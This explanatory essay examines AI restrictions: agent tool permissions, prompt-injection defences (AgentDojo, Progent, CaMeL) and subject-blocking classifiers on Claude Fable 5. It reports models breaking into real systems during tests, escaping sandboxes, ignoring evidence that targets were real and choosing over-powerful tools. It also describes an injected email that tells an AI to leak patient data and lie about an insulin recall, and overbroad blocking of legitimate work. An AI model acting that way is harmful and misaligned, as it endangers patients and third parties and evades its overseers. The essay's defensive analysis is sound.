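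Restricting a system to approved documents does much less to stop a user who intends harm. A hospital's approved documents may have to include a poisons handbook, and the general model behind the assistant probably contains much of the same information. The hospital would need a separate safeguard, such as blocking the topic, to keep that information from a would-be poisoner.

The effect of unanswered questions depends on the setting. Someone who gets no answer about income tax can read the website or phone the tax office. In medicine, getting no answer can be as dangerous as getting a wrong one. Wu and colleagues scored a hypothetical adviser that recommended nothing and found the potential for severe harm in 37% of cases, more than with any system they tested. Omissions also made up over 80% of the real systems' severe errors. An assistant makes this kind of error if it fails to recommend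 an urgent test because no approved guideline mentions the test, even if every sentence it writes is true and properly cited.

The people who choose the documents therefore influence which views and facts the answers include, as well as their accuracy. Someone who asks GOV.UK Chat about a benefit gets the government's account of the rules, but not a charity's view of how officials apply them. The pharmacy assistant's answers would likewise depend on whoever approves the hospital's guidelines. If that person includes a manufacturer's leaflet but leaves out a recent safety study, the assistant could quote the leaflet correctly without mentioning the danger the study found.

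## What does limiting an agent's tools prevent, and what work is lost?

A closed corpus limits what an assistant reads, but not what its tools let it do. An agent that can send email, pay invoices or delete records may cause harm before anyone can check its work. The usual remedy is to take away every tool the work doesn't need. This can stop an attack even after it has fooled the model, but attackers often need the same tools as the user.

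### Least privilege

Limiting an agent's tools follows the principle of least privilege: a program gets only the access its task requires and gives up any extra access as soon as it has finished the step that needed it. Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder included this principle in a 1975 paper among eight for designing secure computer systems. *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) applies several of the eight to agents.

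This suits ordinary software, because the developer knows in advance what the software is for. A phone app that scans barcodes needs the camera but not the user's contacts, and an expert can inspect its code to confirm this. An agent has no fixed purpose. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a site where programmers track their work. The agent should be able to open one page and write in one box, with no access to the rest of the user's account, but nobody could have written that rule before the user typed the request.

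Then the user asks for a summary of the same issue, which requires different access. The software could clear the agent's memory and work out new permissions from the new request alone. That is secure, but the agent loses whatever it had learned. If the agent keeps its memory, text that a stranger wrote on the page may influence which permissions it gets next.

It can also be hard to find the right place to apply a rule. Many agents use a web browser by clicking and typing, and the same click might open a page or confirm a payment, so a rule about clicks is nearly useless. Christodorescu and colleagues describe ceLLMate, a system that instead checks the messages the browser sends to the website, where the two actions look different.

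Permissions that are harmless separately can be risky in combination. Parisel (2026) argues in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* that reviewing each permission on its own will miss this risk. Suppose one of the hospital's agents reads suppliers' emails and saves notes in a shared folder, while another reads the folder and pays invoices. Neither has more access than its job requires, but a hostile email can now influence a payment.

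### An assistant reads a hostile email

Suppose the head pharmacist asks the assistant each morning to summarise the overnight email. One message appears to come from a supplier. The sender has added instructions below the delivery times, in white text on a white background, telling any AI system that reads them to forward the patient list to an outside address, delete the message, and report that the manufacturer has withdrawn its recall of a faulty batch of insulin.

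This is a prompt injection, which can work because a language model receives its user's instructions and the supplier's email both as text and has no formal way to tell them apart. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a way around authorisation. The attacker has no access to the pharmacy's records, so they use the assistant's access. Security researchers call a program used in this way a confused deputy.

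The table compares an assistant that has every email tool with one whose allowlist contains only the search and read tools. It assumes that the injection fools the model in both cases.

| Action | Every email tool | Search and read only |
|---|---|---|
| Forward the patient list | Happens | Impossible |
| Delete the hostile message | Happens | Impossible |
| Report falsely that the recall is over | Happens | Happens |
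| Answer a ward's question about a delivery, as the pharmacist wants | Works | Fails |

The allowlist prevents the leak and the deletion without anyone having to recognise the attack. In *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, Iyer and Babu (2026) give the similar example of an assistant that is asked only to summarise a message, and so doesn't need tools that send, forward or delete. If it has those tools while it reads a stranger's email, the only defence is the model's refusal to misuse them.

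Limiting the assistant's tools does not prevent the false report, because the assistant needs no tool to write it. This could be the most serious of the three harms, since a patient might receive the faulty insulin. To prevent that harm, someone has to check the recall with the manufacturer.

Without the sending tool, the assistant can't reply to anyone. The pharmacist could add the tool to the list, but that would make the leak possible again, because, as *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) notes, an injection can get data out in a plausible-looking email once sending is allowed. As a compromise, the assistant could save drafts for the pharmacist to send, though this takes up the pharmacist's time. Or it could send messages only to hospital addresses, which would let it answer the ward but not the supplier.

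### The AgentDojo test

To measure how often such attacks succeed, Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentDojo*, built a set of simulated workplaces that later studies have reused. There are four settings, covering office work, the messaging service Slack, travel booking and banking, with 74 tools between them. The team wrote 97 ordinary tasks, such as paying a bill described in a file, and 27 goals for an attacker, such as sending as much money as possible to the attacker's account. They then paired every task with every attacker's goal in the same setting:

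(40 × 6) + (21 × 5) + (20 × 7) + (16 × 9) = 629 cases

After each run, an ordinary program inspects the simulated mailbox or bank account to check whether the agent did the user's task and whether the attacker succeeded. The check doesn't use a language model because an injection that fooled the agent might fool that model too.

Even without an attack, none of the 2024 models completed more than about two thirds of the tasks. When the injected message used the right names for the user and the model, it succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-4o 47.7% of the time, and a wrong name roughly halved that rate. In the Slack setting, where the attacker controlled much of the text the agent read, attacks on GPT-4o succeeded 92% of the time. More capable models tended to be easier to attack, partly because weaker ones often failed at the attacker's task as well.

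The defence closest to an allowlist was a tool filter. Before reading anything from outside, the model chose the tools it would need for the task and lost access to the others. The filter lowered the attack success rate to 7.5%. It worked well because many of the tasks only required reading, while the attacks required sending or changing something.

Debenedetti and colleagues also describe where the filter fails. Sometimes the agent can't choose its tools in advance, because what it finds in one step determines what it must do next. In 17% of the cases, the tools needed for the task were also enough for the attack. For example, an agent needs a payment tool to pay a bill, and an attacker can steal money with that tool alone.

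The effect on ordinary work is less clear. Many of the defences the team tested slightly increased the number of tasks completed when there was no attack, presumably because they reminded the model of its original instructions. Other researchers later tested the same filter and found that agents completed noticeably fewer tasks. When the agent was under attack, completion fell by 15% to 20% with any of the defences.

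### Permissions for each task

A fixed allowlist is easy to check and doesn't require trusting a model to write it. But it has to cover everything the assistant will ever be asked to do, so it usually allows more than any single task needs. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) instead gives the agent a new set of permissions for each task and revises them as the agent works. Its rules cover the details of each action as well as the choice of tool, so a rule can allow messages to only one person.

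In their example, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice:

1. A language model reads the request and writes the first set of rules. These allow only a search for that email.
2. The email asks for a summary of the user's recent messages, posted to the user's Slack account. The language model proposes adding tools to read recent messages, look up the account and post to Slack. This widens the agent's permissions, so it needs approval.
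3. The agent finds the account name. The language model proposes that posts may go only to that account. This narrows the permissions, so it takes effect automatically.
4. One of the recent messages contains an injection that tells the agent to forward the inbox to a stranger. If the language model falls for it and proposes adding the tool for sending email, that again needs approval. If the approver refuses, the inbox stays private and the agent can still post the summary.

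An ordinary program, not a language model, decides whether a change widens the permissions. If A(P) is the set of actions that the current rules allow and A(P′) is the set that the proposed rules would allow, the change takes effect without approval only if

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

which means that the new rules allow nothing that the old ones did not. An injection can therefore fool every language model in the system and still not add to the agent's powers, unless the approver is fooled too.

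With GPT-4o as the agent, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0% on the AgentDojo benchmark and from 70.3% to 3.9% on another benchmark, ASB. The agents completed about as many ordinary tasks as before. In further tests with other models, task completion held steady or fell slightly.

The guarantee contributed little to these results. To simulate a careless user, Shi and colleagues had the system approve every request for wider permissions, so the low figures mostly show that the language model wrote good rules. Its initial rules, without any updates, had already reduced attack success on AgentDojo to 2.5%. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that hostile text could lead Progent to relax its own limits when it updates them. The approval step is meant to catch this, but it can't if the user approves every request.

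Progent also doesn't stop attacks that change only what the agent writes, so the false report about the insulin would still reach the pharmacist. Shi and colleagues excluded two of AgentDojo's attacks from their tests for a related reason. These attacks tried to make the agent recommend a particular hotel, which a dishonest hotel could also achieve by lying in its listing.

Iyer and Babu hide a risky tool until the agent needs it and has permission to use it. The tool for sending email, for example, stays hidden until a trusted step has confirmed the recipient. In tests that included seven commercially hosted models, this stopped the injected calls to risky tools that it was designed to stop, and the agents still completed tasks that required permission. The protection failed when an injection could forge the confirmation. It also doesn't prevent misuse of a tool after the agent has properly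 gained access to it.

### Separating instructions from data

Another approach keeps hostile text away from the part of the system that makes decisions. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and other researchers introduced in 2025, does this with two language models. Suppose the pharmacist asks the system to summarise the week's supplier emails and send the summary to a colleague, Dr Khan. One model sees only this request and writes a short program that finds the emails, has the second model summarise them and sends the result to Dr Khan. The second model reads the emails and writes the summary but has no tools.

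Hidden text in an email can distort the summary, but it can't add a step to the program or change the recipient, because the model that wrote the program never saw the email. The software that runs the program also tracks where each piece of data came from, so it can enforce rules such as never sending private data to someone who has no right to read it.

The drawback is that the first model has to plan without seeing the data. Its program can include alternatives that depend on the emails, such as one step if a delivery is late and another if it isn't. But if the pharmacist asks the assistant to do whatever Alice's email says, the first model can't write the steps because it can't read the email. Progent can handle that request if someone approves the extra permissions.

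CaMeL's protection can fail when several agents work together. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) set up a coordinating agent that could call on one agent to search a database and another to send messages. CaMeL protected all three. The researchers planted an instruction in the database, then asked the system to send a colleague a summary of some job applications. The coordinator and the database agent correctly treated the database text as untrusted. But the coordinator included the summary in its request to the messaging agent, which treats everything in a request as a trusted instruction. The messaging agent sent the applicants' details to an outside address as well as to the colleague.

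A new version, multi-CaMeL, fixes this by having agents pass instructions and data to each other separately. The table compares it with the other defences. The rows come from different tests and models, so the reductions are more informative than the final figures.

| Defence | Attack success without it | Attack success with it | Effect on ordinary tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool filter (AgentDojo) | At least 47.7% | 7.5% | Disputed |
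| Progent (AgentDojo) | 39.9% | 1.0% | Little or none |
| Progent (ASB) | 70.3% | 3.9% | Little or none |
| CaMeL in each agent | 12.9% | 0.2% | Some loss |
| Multi-CaMeL | 12.9% | 0.0% | Some loss, but modest with the strongest models |

The difference between 0.2% and 0.0% is small, but the benchmark's standard attacks were not designed to exploit the gap between agents. An attacker who knew about the gap could do much better, as the job applications show.

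Newer models also resist injections better on their own. In Shi and colleagues' tests, attacks on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded only 6.8% of the time with no added defence, and 0.5% of the time with Progent. That may seem good enough without any restriction, but an attacker can usually try more than once. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is

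1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

Real attempts are not independent, since a message that fails once will often fail again. Still, a model that usually refuses will sometimes comply, so security researchers prefer a rule that an ordinary program enforces every time.

### When an agent picks a stronger tool than it needs

Even a sensible set of permissions often leaves the agent with a choice of tools. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu et al., 2026) tests whether agents choose the least powerful one that will do the job. Each of its 544 scenarios has three limited tools and three more powerful ones, and any of the six could complete the task. In one scenario, the agent has to record that an employee has a new manager. It can use the normal personnel system, which keeps a log and notifies the people affected, or edit the company database directly and bypass the checks.

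Six of the eleven models used a powerful tool before trying all the limited ones in more than 30% of scenarios. The rate was 64.9% for Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, and below 10% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5.

Agents used powerful tools much more often when limited tools had temporary faults. When an agent first tried a limited tool, it got an error unrelated to its permissions, such as a lost connection. GPT-5.2 began with a powerful tool in 5 scenarios. It switched to a powerful tool in 13 scenarios after trying a single limited tool, and in 35 after trying two.

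Ordinary safety training doesn't reliably stop models from using unnecessarily powerful tools. Yang and colleagues tested two small models that had learned to refuse harmful requests. One model's score for harmful behaviour fell from 41.9% to 6.7%, but its use of unnecessarily powerful tools rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. Training aimed directly at the problem worked better, reducing the rate for Qwen3-8B from 64.9% to 27.0% with almost no change in its scores on general knowledge, mathematics and tool use.

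A simpler idea is to tell the agent how powerful each tool is. Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, ran the same scenarios on eight models. In some runs they added a label, such as "administer, cost 9/10", to each tool's description. In others they told the agent to use the least powerful tool and to retry after an error, or did both. The table shows the results for Qwen3.5-397B, a large open-weight model.

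| What the agent was given | Used a powerful tool too early | Used one at any point | Completed the task | Completed it without a powerful tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 38.4% | 77.2% | 96.0% | 18.8% |
| Labels | 19.1% | 73.0% | 94.5% | 21.5% |
| Instruction | 9.9% | 53.5% | 93.0% | 39.5% |
| Both | 2.9% | 39.3% | 90.4% | 51.1% |

The labels halved the number of early switches to powerful tools, but mostly by delaying them. The agent tried each limited tool once, got an error each time and then used a powerful one, although a second attempt with any of the limited tools would have worked. The instruction was more effective, probably because it told the agent to retry. With both the labels and the instruction, the agent completed about half the tasks without a powerful tool, but its completion rate was 5.6 percentage points lower than with neither.

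The content of the labels mattered. Labels showing each tool's typical response time didn't help any model, and they made DeepSeek-v3.2 more likely to use powerful tools too early.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest rate of early switches, at 1.5% without the extra instruction. But it completed only 19.9% of the tasks, because it usually tried each limited tool once, then stopped and reported the errors. In a pharmacy, stopping might be right after a failed attempt to change a patient's record, but irritating when the assistant is checking stock. The instruction raised the model's completion rate to 32.0%.

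Parkinson and colleagues recommend using labels alongside enforced limits, not in place of them. If the pharmacy assistant never needs to edit the database directly, the hospital can remove the tool for doing so. The decision is harder for a tool that the assistant needs twice a year. Leaving it available all year gives the assistant excess access, which a measure called Ajar, described in a later section, is designed to measure. If the hospital removes the tool, someone has to restore it each time the assistant needs it.

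### Approval takes attention

The hospital could keep the rarely used tool and require a person to approve each use. In the Progent tests, the attack success rate on AgentDojo fell to zero when a person reviewed the initial rules and every request for wider permissions. But these reviewers were taking part in a security test, and a busy pharmacist would presumably read the requests less carefully.

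Each request uses some of a person's limited attention. After approving fifty harmless requests, the pharmacist may well approve the next one without reading it, a problem known as approval fatigue. Zhang and colleagues connect this to another of Saltzer and Schroeder's principles, psychological acceptability, which holds that security measures shouldn't make a system much harder to use. People tend to avoid burdensome measures or turn them off, so a hospital that requires too many approvals might end up dropping the requirement altogether.

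Users have less to review if they are asked to approve only the changes that widen an agent's permissions. In Progent, these made up only 6% of the changes to the rules. If a busy day involved 200 changes and each took ten seconds to review, reviewing all of them would take 33 minutes, while reviewing 6% would take two. The earlier AgentDojo result, in which careful review reduced attack success from 1.0% to zero, gives a rough idea of the benefit. That reduction is worth two minutes if the agent can move money, but perhaps not if it only sorts email.

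Another way to save the user's attention is to let a classifier answer most of the requests. Anthropic does this in the "auto mode" of Claude Code, its programming agent. The classifier judges each action that no existing rule allows and blocks those that look dangerous. The agent can then try something else. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, Claude Code asks the user to decide. The user sees far fewer questions, but the classifier can make mistakes that a careful person would not.

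A sandbox, an isolated environment with no route to outside systems, needs even less of the user's attention. If the sandbox is really closed, nothing the agent does inside it should affect anything else, so the user doesn't have to approve each action.

### Four incidents at Anthropic

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during tests of their hacking ability. Each test gave the model a fictional target and a piece of secret information to find. The model was connected to the internet, but its instructions said that it had no internet access and that everything around it was a simulation.

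Anthropic began looking for similar cases after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had escaped a test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports on Anthropic's review of 141,006 test runs. In the most serious case, a model gained access to a database containing several hundred rows of a real company's data. In another, a model published harmful software that 15 real systems installed. Anthropic found a fourth incident in August, about seven months after it happened. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no others as severe.

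The limit failed because Anthropic and Irregular, the outside company that ran the test environment, had misunderstood each other about internet access, and neither knew that the connection was open. Anthropic says that checking every route to the internet before the tests, or watching the logs as they ran, would have helped reveal the problem sooner. The first two affected organisations that Anthropic got in touch with hadn't noticed anything either.

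Telling a model that it is offline does not disconnect it from the internet. Here it probably made things worse by giving the models a reason to treat real systems as part of the exercise. The instructions also didn't say which systems the models were allowed to attack.

Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It later judged the models more harshly, concluding that they had dismissed evidence that the systems were real and had pursued their task recklessly. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. Claude Mythos 5 kept writing that it was in a simulation. When Anthropic reran parts of that test with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model's behaviour hardly changed until the evidence was unmistakable. A third model, used only for research, stopped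 when it realised its target was real, but it usually carried on when Anthropic repeated the test.

Anthropic had turned off its usual safeguards for these tests, so it checked afterwards whether they would have helped. Claude Code's auto mode would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the research model's, perhaps because that run looked so much like an ordinary exercise. A separate monitor that reviews finished transcripts flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions. When Anthropic removed the model's written reasoning from the transcript, the monitor flagged about 50%. It had apparently relied on the model's claim that nothing was real.

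Newer models seem to stay within such limits more often. In simulated programming tasks, Mythos 5 tried to escape its sandbox in 59% of runs, Claude Opus 5 in 15%, and Claude Mythos 5.1 in none. Even so, Anthropic believes that proper isolation from the internet would have prevented all four incidents, regardless of how the models interpreted their situation.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate case in which isolation would not have been an option. The UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access for a test, and the model took unauthorised actions online. Anyone who wants an agent to use the internet has to decide which parts of it the agent may reach.

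Before relying on the rule that the pharmacy's assistant can't email outsiders, the hospital's technicians can simply try to send a message to an outside address from the assistant's account. They should repeat the test whenever a supplier updates the software, since an update could reopen the connection without anyone at the hospital knowing.

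## What does blocking whole subjects cost ordinary users?

Limiting an agent's tools doesn't stop it from answering a dangerous question in text. A company can prevent that by blocking the whole subject, but this also blocks people who ask about it for good reasons. Claude Fable 5 is a useful example because Anthropic released the same model with two levels of restriction.

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic put Fable 5 on general sale with strong safeguards. It offered Claude Mythos 5, the same model without the cybersecurity safeguards, to a small group of organisations that defend computer systems or provide infrastructure. Both models cost the same to use.

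### How a fallback works

Classifiers check each request to Fable 5 and the model's output. At launch they looked for cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and distillation (using a model's answers to train a competing model). When a classifier flags something, a less capable model, at first Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. This is called a fallback.

If a hospital pharmacist had asked at launch how much of a heart drug would be toxic to a patient with failing kidneys, the biology classifier would probably have flagged the question and Opus 4.8 would have answered it. Anthropic argues that this is far better than a refusal. That is surely true for the pharmacist if Opus 4.8 gets the dose right.

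Falling back to a weaker model still disrupts users' work. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that the conversation stays on the weaker model until the user switches back. Even then, the original request may trigger another fallback if it is still in the conversation. The classifiers also check files, search results and the model's memory, so text that the user never typed can cause a block. Software that uses the model through Anthropic's programming interface gets no answer unless its developer has set up a fallback. Anthropic also charges for some blocked requests, including biology requests that the classifier stops before Fable writes anything.

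### The safety margin

Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four categories. The table gives examples of each and describes how Fable 5's classifiers were meant to treat them in the summer of 2026.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission), writing code that exploits a flaw | Block |
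| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other tools can already find, scanning public systems | Allow many requests but block a large fraction |
| Benign | Debugging, installing security updates, asking about past flaws | Allow, apart from mistakes |

Anthropic deliberately blocks much of the low-risk category as part of what it calls a safety margin. Its classifiers flag requests that are probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones get through. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, knowing it would frustrate people.

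Because harmful requests are rare, even an accurate classifier blocks mostly harmless ones. Take an invented example in which ten requests out of a million are harmful. If the classifier has a false positive rate of 1%, meaning that it wrongly blocks 1% of harmless requests, it blocks

0.01 × 999,990 ≈ 10,000

harmless requests. The next table compares this classifier with one that has a wider margin. The numbers are again invented.

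| | Narrow margin | Wide margin |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 1% | 5% |
| Harmless requests blocked | 10,000 | 50,000 |
| Harmful requests blocked | 8 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Total blocks for each harmful request stopped | About 1,250 | About 5,560 |

The wider margin stops one more harmful request and blocks 40,000 more harmless ones. If each wrong block wastes two minutes, that is about 1,300 hours of people's time. A developer might accept this to stop someone making a biological weapon, but would be unlikely to accept it to stop someone cheating at a video game. Anthropic's cybersecurity classifiers don't try to catch game cheating. Preventing one disaster would also mean blocking more than 40,000 harmless requests, since most harmful requests would not lead to a disaster even if the model answered them.

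Moving the margin reduces one kind of error but increases the other. To reduce both, the developer has to build a classifier that is better at telling the two kinds of request apart, which takes time.

### Why Anthropic started with broad blocks

Anthropic had long blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. It said it blocked more with Fable 5 because it had become more worried about well-resourced groups seeking help with dangerous research, and because its models had become better at real scientific work. In one test, models of this class outperformed specialised protein models at predicting how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell, without any training for the task. The skill is useful for gene therapy, but someone might also use it to design a dangerous virus.

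In biology, harmless and harmful work can look the same. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example that scientists must grow a pathogen to make a live vaccine against it. The company therefore launched Fable 5 with almost all biology blocked. Building a more precise classifier first would have delayed the model for everyone by weeks or months. Dianne Penn, a head of product management at Anthropic, made a similar case in Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) and accepted that some legitimate scientific and security work would go to the weaker model.

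In Leike's terms, Anthropic imposed a performance tax on some users to avoid a delay for all of them. That seems a reasonable trade-off for a few weeks, because biologists who fell back to Opus 4.8 were using the best model they would have had if Anthropic had held Fable back. The argument gets weaker the longer the blocks last, and in November Fable still blocked most biology research.

### What users reported

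At launch, Anthropic said that the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. SecurityBrief UK quotes a practitioner who took this to be a false positive rate of roughly 5%, but it is a different quantity. It includes correct blocks, and it counts sessions, which may contain many requests. If a session has 20 requests and each has an independent 0.25% chance of triggering a block, the chance of at least one is

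1 − 0.9975²⁰ ≈ 4.9%

so a low error rate per request could still affect one session in twenty.

The average also hides large differences between users. Suppose 3% of sessions concern biology or security and 90% of those trigger a fallback, while only 1% of other sessions do. The overall rate would be about 3.7%, within Anthropic's figure, even though the model would be nearly useless to specialists in those fields. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, the testing company Artificial Analysis measured a somewhat higher rate than Anthropic's, with fallbacks on roughly 8% of the tasks in its ten-test index. The two figures don't contradict each other, because Anthropic's is a share of sessions rather than tasks.

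Security researchers complained at once. SC Media quotes Valentina Palmiotti, who leads offensive research at IBM's X-Force, as saying that Fable 5 rejected anything tangentially related to security, including a request to read a blog post. Matt Suiche, a security specialist, found that asking it to "write secure code" set off the safeguards. The practitioner in SecurityBrief UK reported frequent fallbacks on prompts that mentioned CVEs, the catalogue entries for publicly known flaws. Anthropic's list classes secure coding and questions about past flaws as benign, so these were mistakes by the company's own standard.

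Scientists had similar trouble. The Executive Brief's *Claude Fable 5 blocks “Hello” in under 5% of sessions, Anthropic admits* describes a report on fallbacks in Claude Code by Mike Famulare, who models diseases at part of the Gates Foundation. Customers and researchers said that even a first message could be blocked. This may be because the classifiers also read project files, and a disease modeller's files are full of words that can trigger a biology classifier.

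AI researchers had a different objection. The model's documentation said that Anthropic would limit Fable 5's help with developing advanced language models without showing users when it did so. A researcher who doesn't know that an answer was weakened won't know to try the question elsewhere, and may blame a failed experiment on the idea instead of the assistant. *Claude Fable 5 curbs* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the hidden version lasted barely two days. Anthropic apologised and replaced it with a visible fallback. Simon Willison, who blogs about software and AI, welcomed the change but would have preferred Anthropic to drop the restriction altogether.

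### Tighter, then looser

On 30 June, as it prepared to restore Fable 5 after a suspension (covered in the next section), Anthropic announced a stricter cybersecurity classifier. It had trained the classifier after outside researchers found a way around the original safeguards, although its tests showed that weaker models could do the same work. Anthropic admitted that the new classifier would flag more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. The change therefore inconvenienced programmers who had nothing to do with security, in order to block help that was already available elsewhere.

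For biology, Anthropic instead reduced the blocking. Over several weeks, it rewrote the rules that define what the biology classifier should block, describing the harmless uses in detail. It asked experts to comment, retrained the classifier and checked that it still generally flagged dangerous and dual-use research. The new version, released in August, cut biology fallbacks by about 85%. People could now ask Fable 5 about symptoms, lab results and school biology with far fewer interruptions. Biology requests that were still blocked went to the newer Claude Opus 5.

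By then the blocks had become a running joke. In *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, Constantin (2026) quotes one observer's quip that the model still wouldn't explain how babies are made. She also reports that some users' sessions stopped mid-task, which is a bigger nuisance when an agent has been working alone for an hour.

The next two versions of the model brought further reductions. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* describes the September release, and Pogorelec's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) gives figures for the November one. All the numbers in the table are Anthropic's own measurements.

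| Change | Products measured | Compared with | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology update, August | Anthropic's products generally | Safeguards at launch | Biology fallbacks: about 85% |
| Fable 5.1, September | Claude Code, per session | Previous safeguards on Fable 5 | Cybersecurity interventions: about 60% |
| Fable 5.2, November | The claude.ai chatbot, Claude Code and Cowork, taken together | Fable 5.1 | All blocks: about 55%; cybersecurity: about 60%; biology: about 40% |

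If the two biology reductions applied to the same mix of requests, together they would leave 9% of the original fallbacks (0.15 × 0.6). This is only a rough estimate because the company measured them at different times and on different products. The September reduction in cybersecurity blocks may partly undo the 30 June increase.

Anthropic also described the August figure of 85% in two different ways. In the announcement, it applied the figure to biology fallbacks in general, but on the September page it applied it to harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. The difference matters to professionals because the update was not meant to let their requests through.

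A classifier may block fewer requests because it has become more accurate or because the company has decided to allow more. Both happened with Fable 5.1. Anthropic let it look for flaws in software, which the earlier rules had partly restricted, but not write code to exploit them. That change is probably sensible, since people who maintain software have to find its flaws before they can fix them, but it doesn't show that the classifier makes fewer mistakes. Anthropic says Fable 5.2's safeguards are as robust as those of 5.1. Outsiders would need to know how many harmful requests each version misses, as well as how many requests it blocks, to judge whether blocking less weakened the safeguards.

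### The cost of each fallback

Users lose little from a fallback if the second model is nearly as good, as it often was in the summer. On Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert questions in many subjects, Fable 5 scored 57.8% and Opus 5 scored 56.6%, both without tools. On a set of scientific research tasks, Fable 5 scored 24.7% and Opus 5 29.0%, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

The gap grew in September, when Fable 5.1 scored 52.6% on the same research tasks, so a scientist whose request went to Opus 5 might now get much weaker help. Blocked cybersecurity requests still went to Opus 4.8 in November, though Anthropic had released stronger Opus models by then. Users of Fable 5.2 meet fewer fallbacks than users of the first version did, but may lose more each time.

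Anthropic's September results also give a nearly direct measurement of the performance lost to safeguards. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of programming agents, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1, with its normal safeguards on, scored 55.8%. The gap is 5.1 percentage points, a loss of about 8% relative to the Mythos score. Because the two are the same model, the gap is probably due mostly to the safeguards, apart from chance variation between runs. Few comparisons of restricted and unrestricted systems isolate the effect of the restrictions this well. But the figure depends on how many of the test's tasks look like hacking, and someone who builds ordinary websites would presumably lose less.

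Anthropic acknowledged in August that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. The company defines a false positive as a block on something outside the area it means to restrict. A virologist's vaccine work is inside that area, so blocking it counts as a success for the classifier, even if the work is harmless. Better classifiers won't fix this unless Anthropic also changes the rules.

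Anthropic says that health professionals now get more help with clinical tasks, but it lists toxicology among the subjects that still trigger a fallback to another model. A pharmacist's question about a toxic dose falls into both categories, so the pharmacist can't tell in advance which model will answer it.

### Trusted access

A classifier can assess what someone asks but usually can't confirm who they are. That is a serious weakness in penetration testing, where the steps are a crime unless the system's owner has agreed to them. Under trusted access, the company checks the person or organisation once and then gives them a version of the model with fewer restrictions.

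Anthropic runs two such programs. The Cyber Verification Program began by reducing safeguards on some Opus and Sonnet models for defensive security work. The Life Sciences Verification Program gives professionals a version of Mythos with biology safeguards suited to research and development. Its other safeguards stay in place. Anthropic developed this program with the US government and had enrolled the first participants by late August.

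In September, only a set of US organisations could use Mythos 5.1. By 9 November, when Anthropic published *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), it had expanded both programmes and was inviting organisations in cybersecurity and biomedical research to apply. *Life Science Research Special Access Program* describes a comparable OpenAI scheme, open to select institutions that already have service agreements with the company. OpenAI says it considers their governance, biosafety and security before granting access. It acknowledges that the standard safeguards can cause high friction for some researchers doing beneficial work.

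Vetting of this kind favours people who belong to established institutions. Anthropic's September announcement mentioned vetted individuals as well as organisations, but an independent security researcher or a biologist between jobs will find it harder to prove a legitimate purpose than a drug company with a compliance department. A small laboratory may lack the staff to handle an application. Researchers abroad may have to wait for access that their American competitors already have. Even a scientist whose credentials Anthropic has checked may not qualify. In August, Anthropic offered scientists 10,000 free or discounted subscriptions and required each laboratory's leader to prove their position at an academic or non-profit institution. It still limited the scientists working in biology and chemistry to Opus models.

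Trusted access also does little for people who only occasionally need a blocked subject. A pharmacist with two toxicology questions a year, a teacher preparing a lesson on viruses and a parent whose child has swallowed a cleaning product are all unlikely to apply to a programme for research professionals. They depend on the classifier being accurate and the fallback model being good.

Vetting also has limits as a safeguard. It makes getting help with a weapon harder for a stranger, but an approved laboratory may employ someone who means harm, or lose a password to someone who does. The company would still have to monitor approved users, and this work would grow as it approved more people.

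A company can avoid some of the vetting by offering the stronger model only inside a product with a fixed purpose. Pogorelec reports that businesses on Anthropic's Claude Enterprise plan can use Mythos 5.2 inside Claude Security without joining the Cyber Verification Program. Claude Security scans their code for flaws, checks for new ones as the code changes and tracks whether anyone has fixed them. This is close to Drexler's idea of a bounded service. A hospital could use it to check its pharmacy software without gaining a general assistant for breaking into other people's systems. The pharmacist with a question about a toxic dose would still have to ask Fable.

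## When do users leave for less restricted systems?

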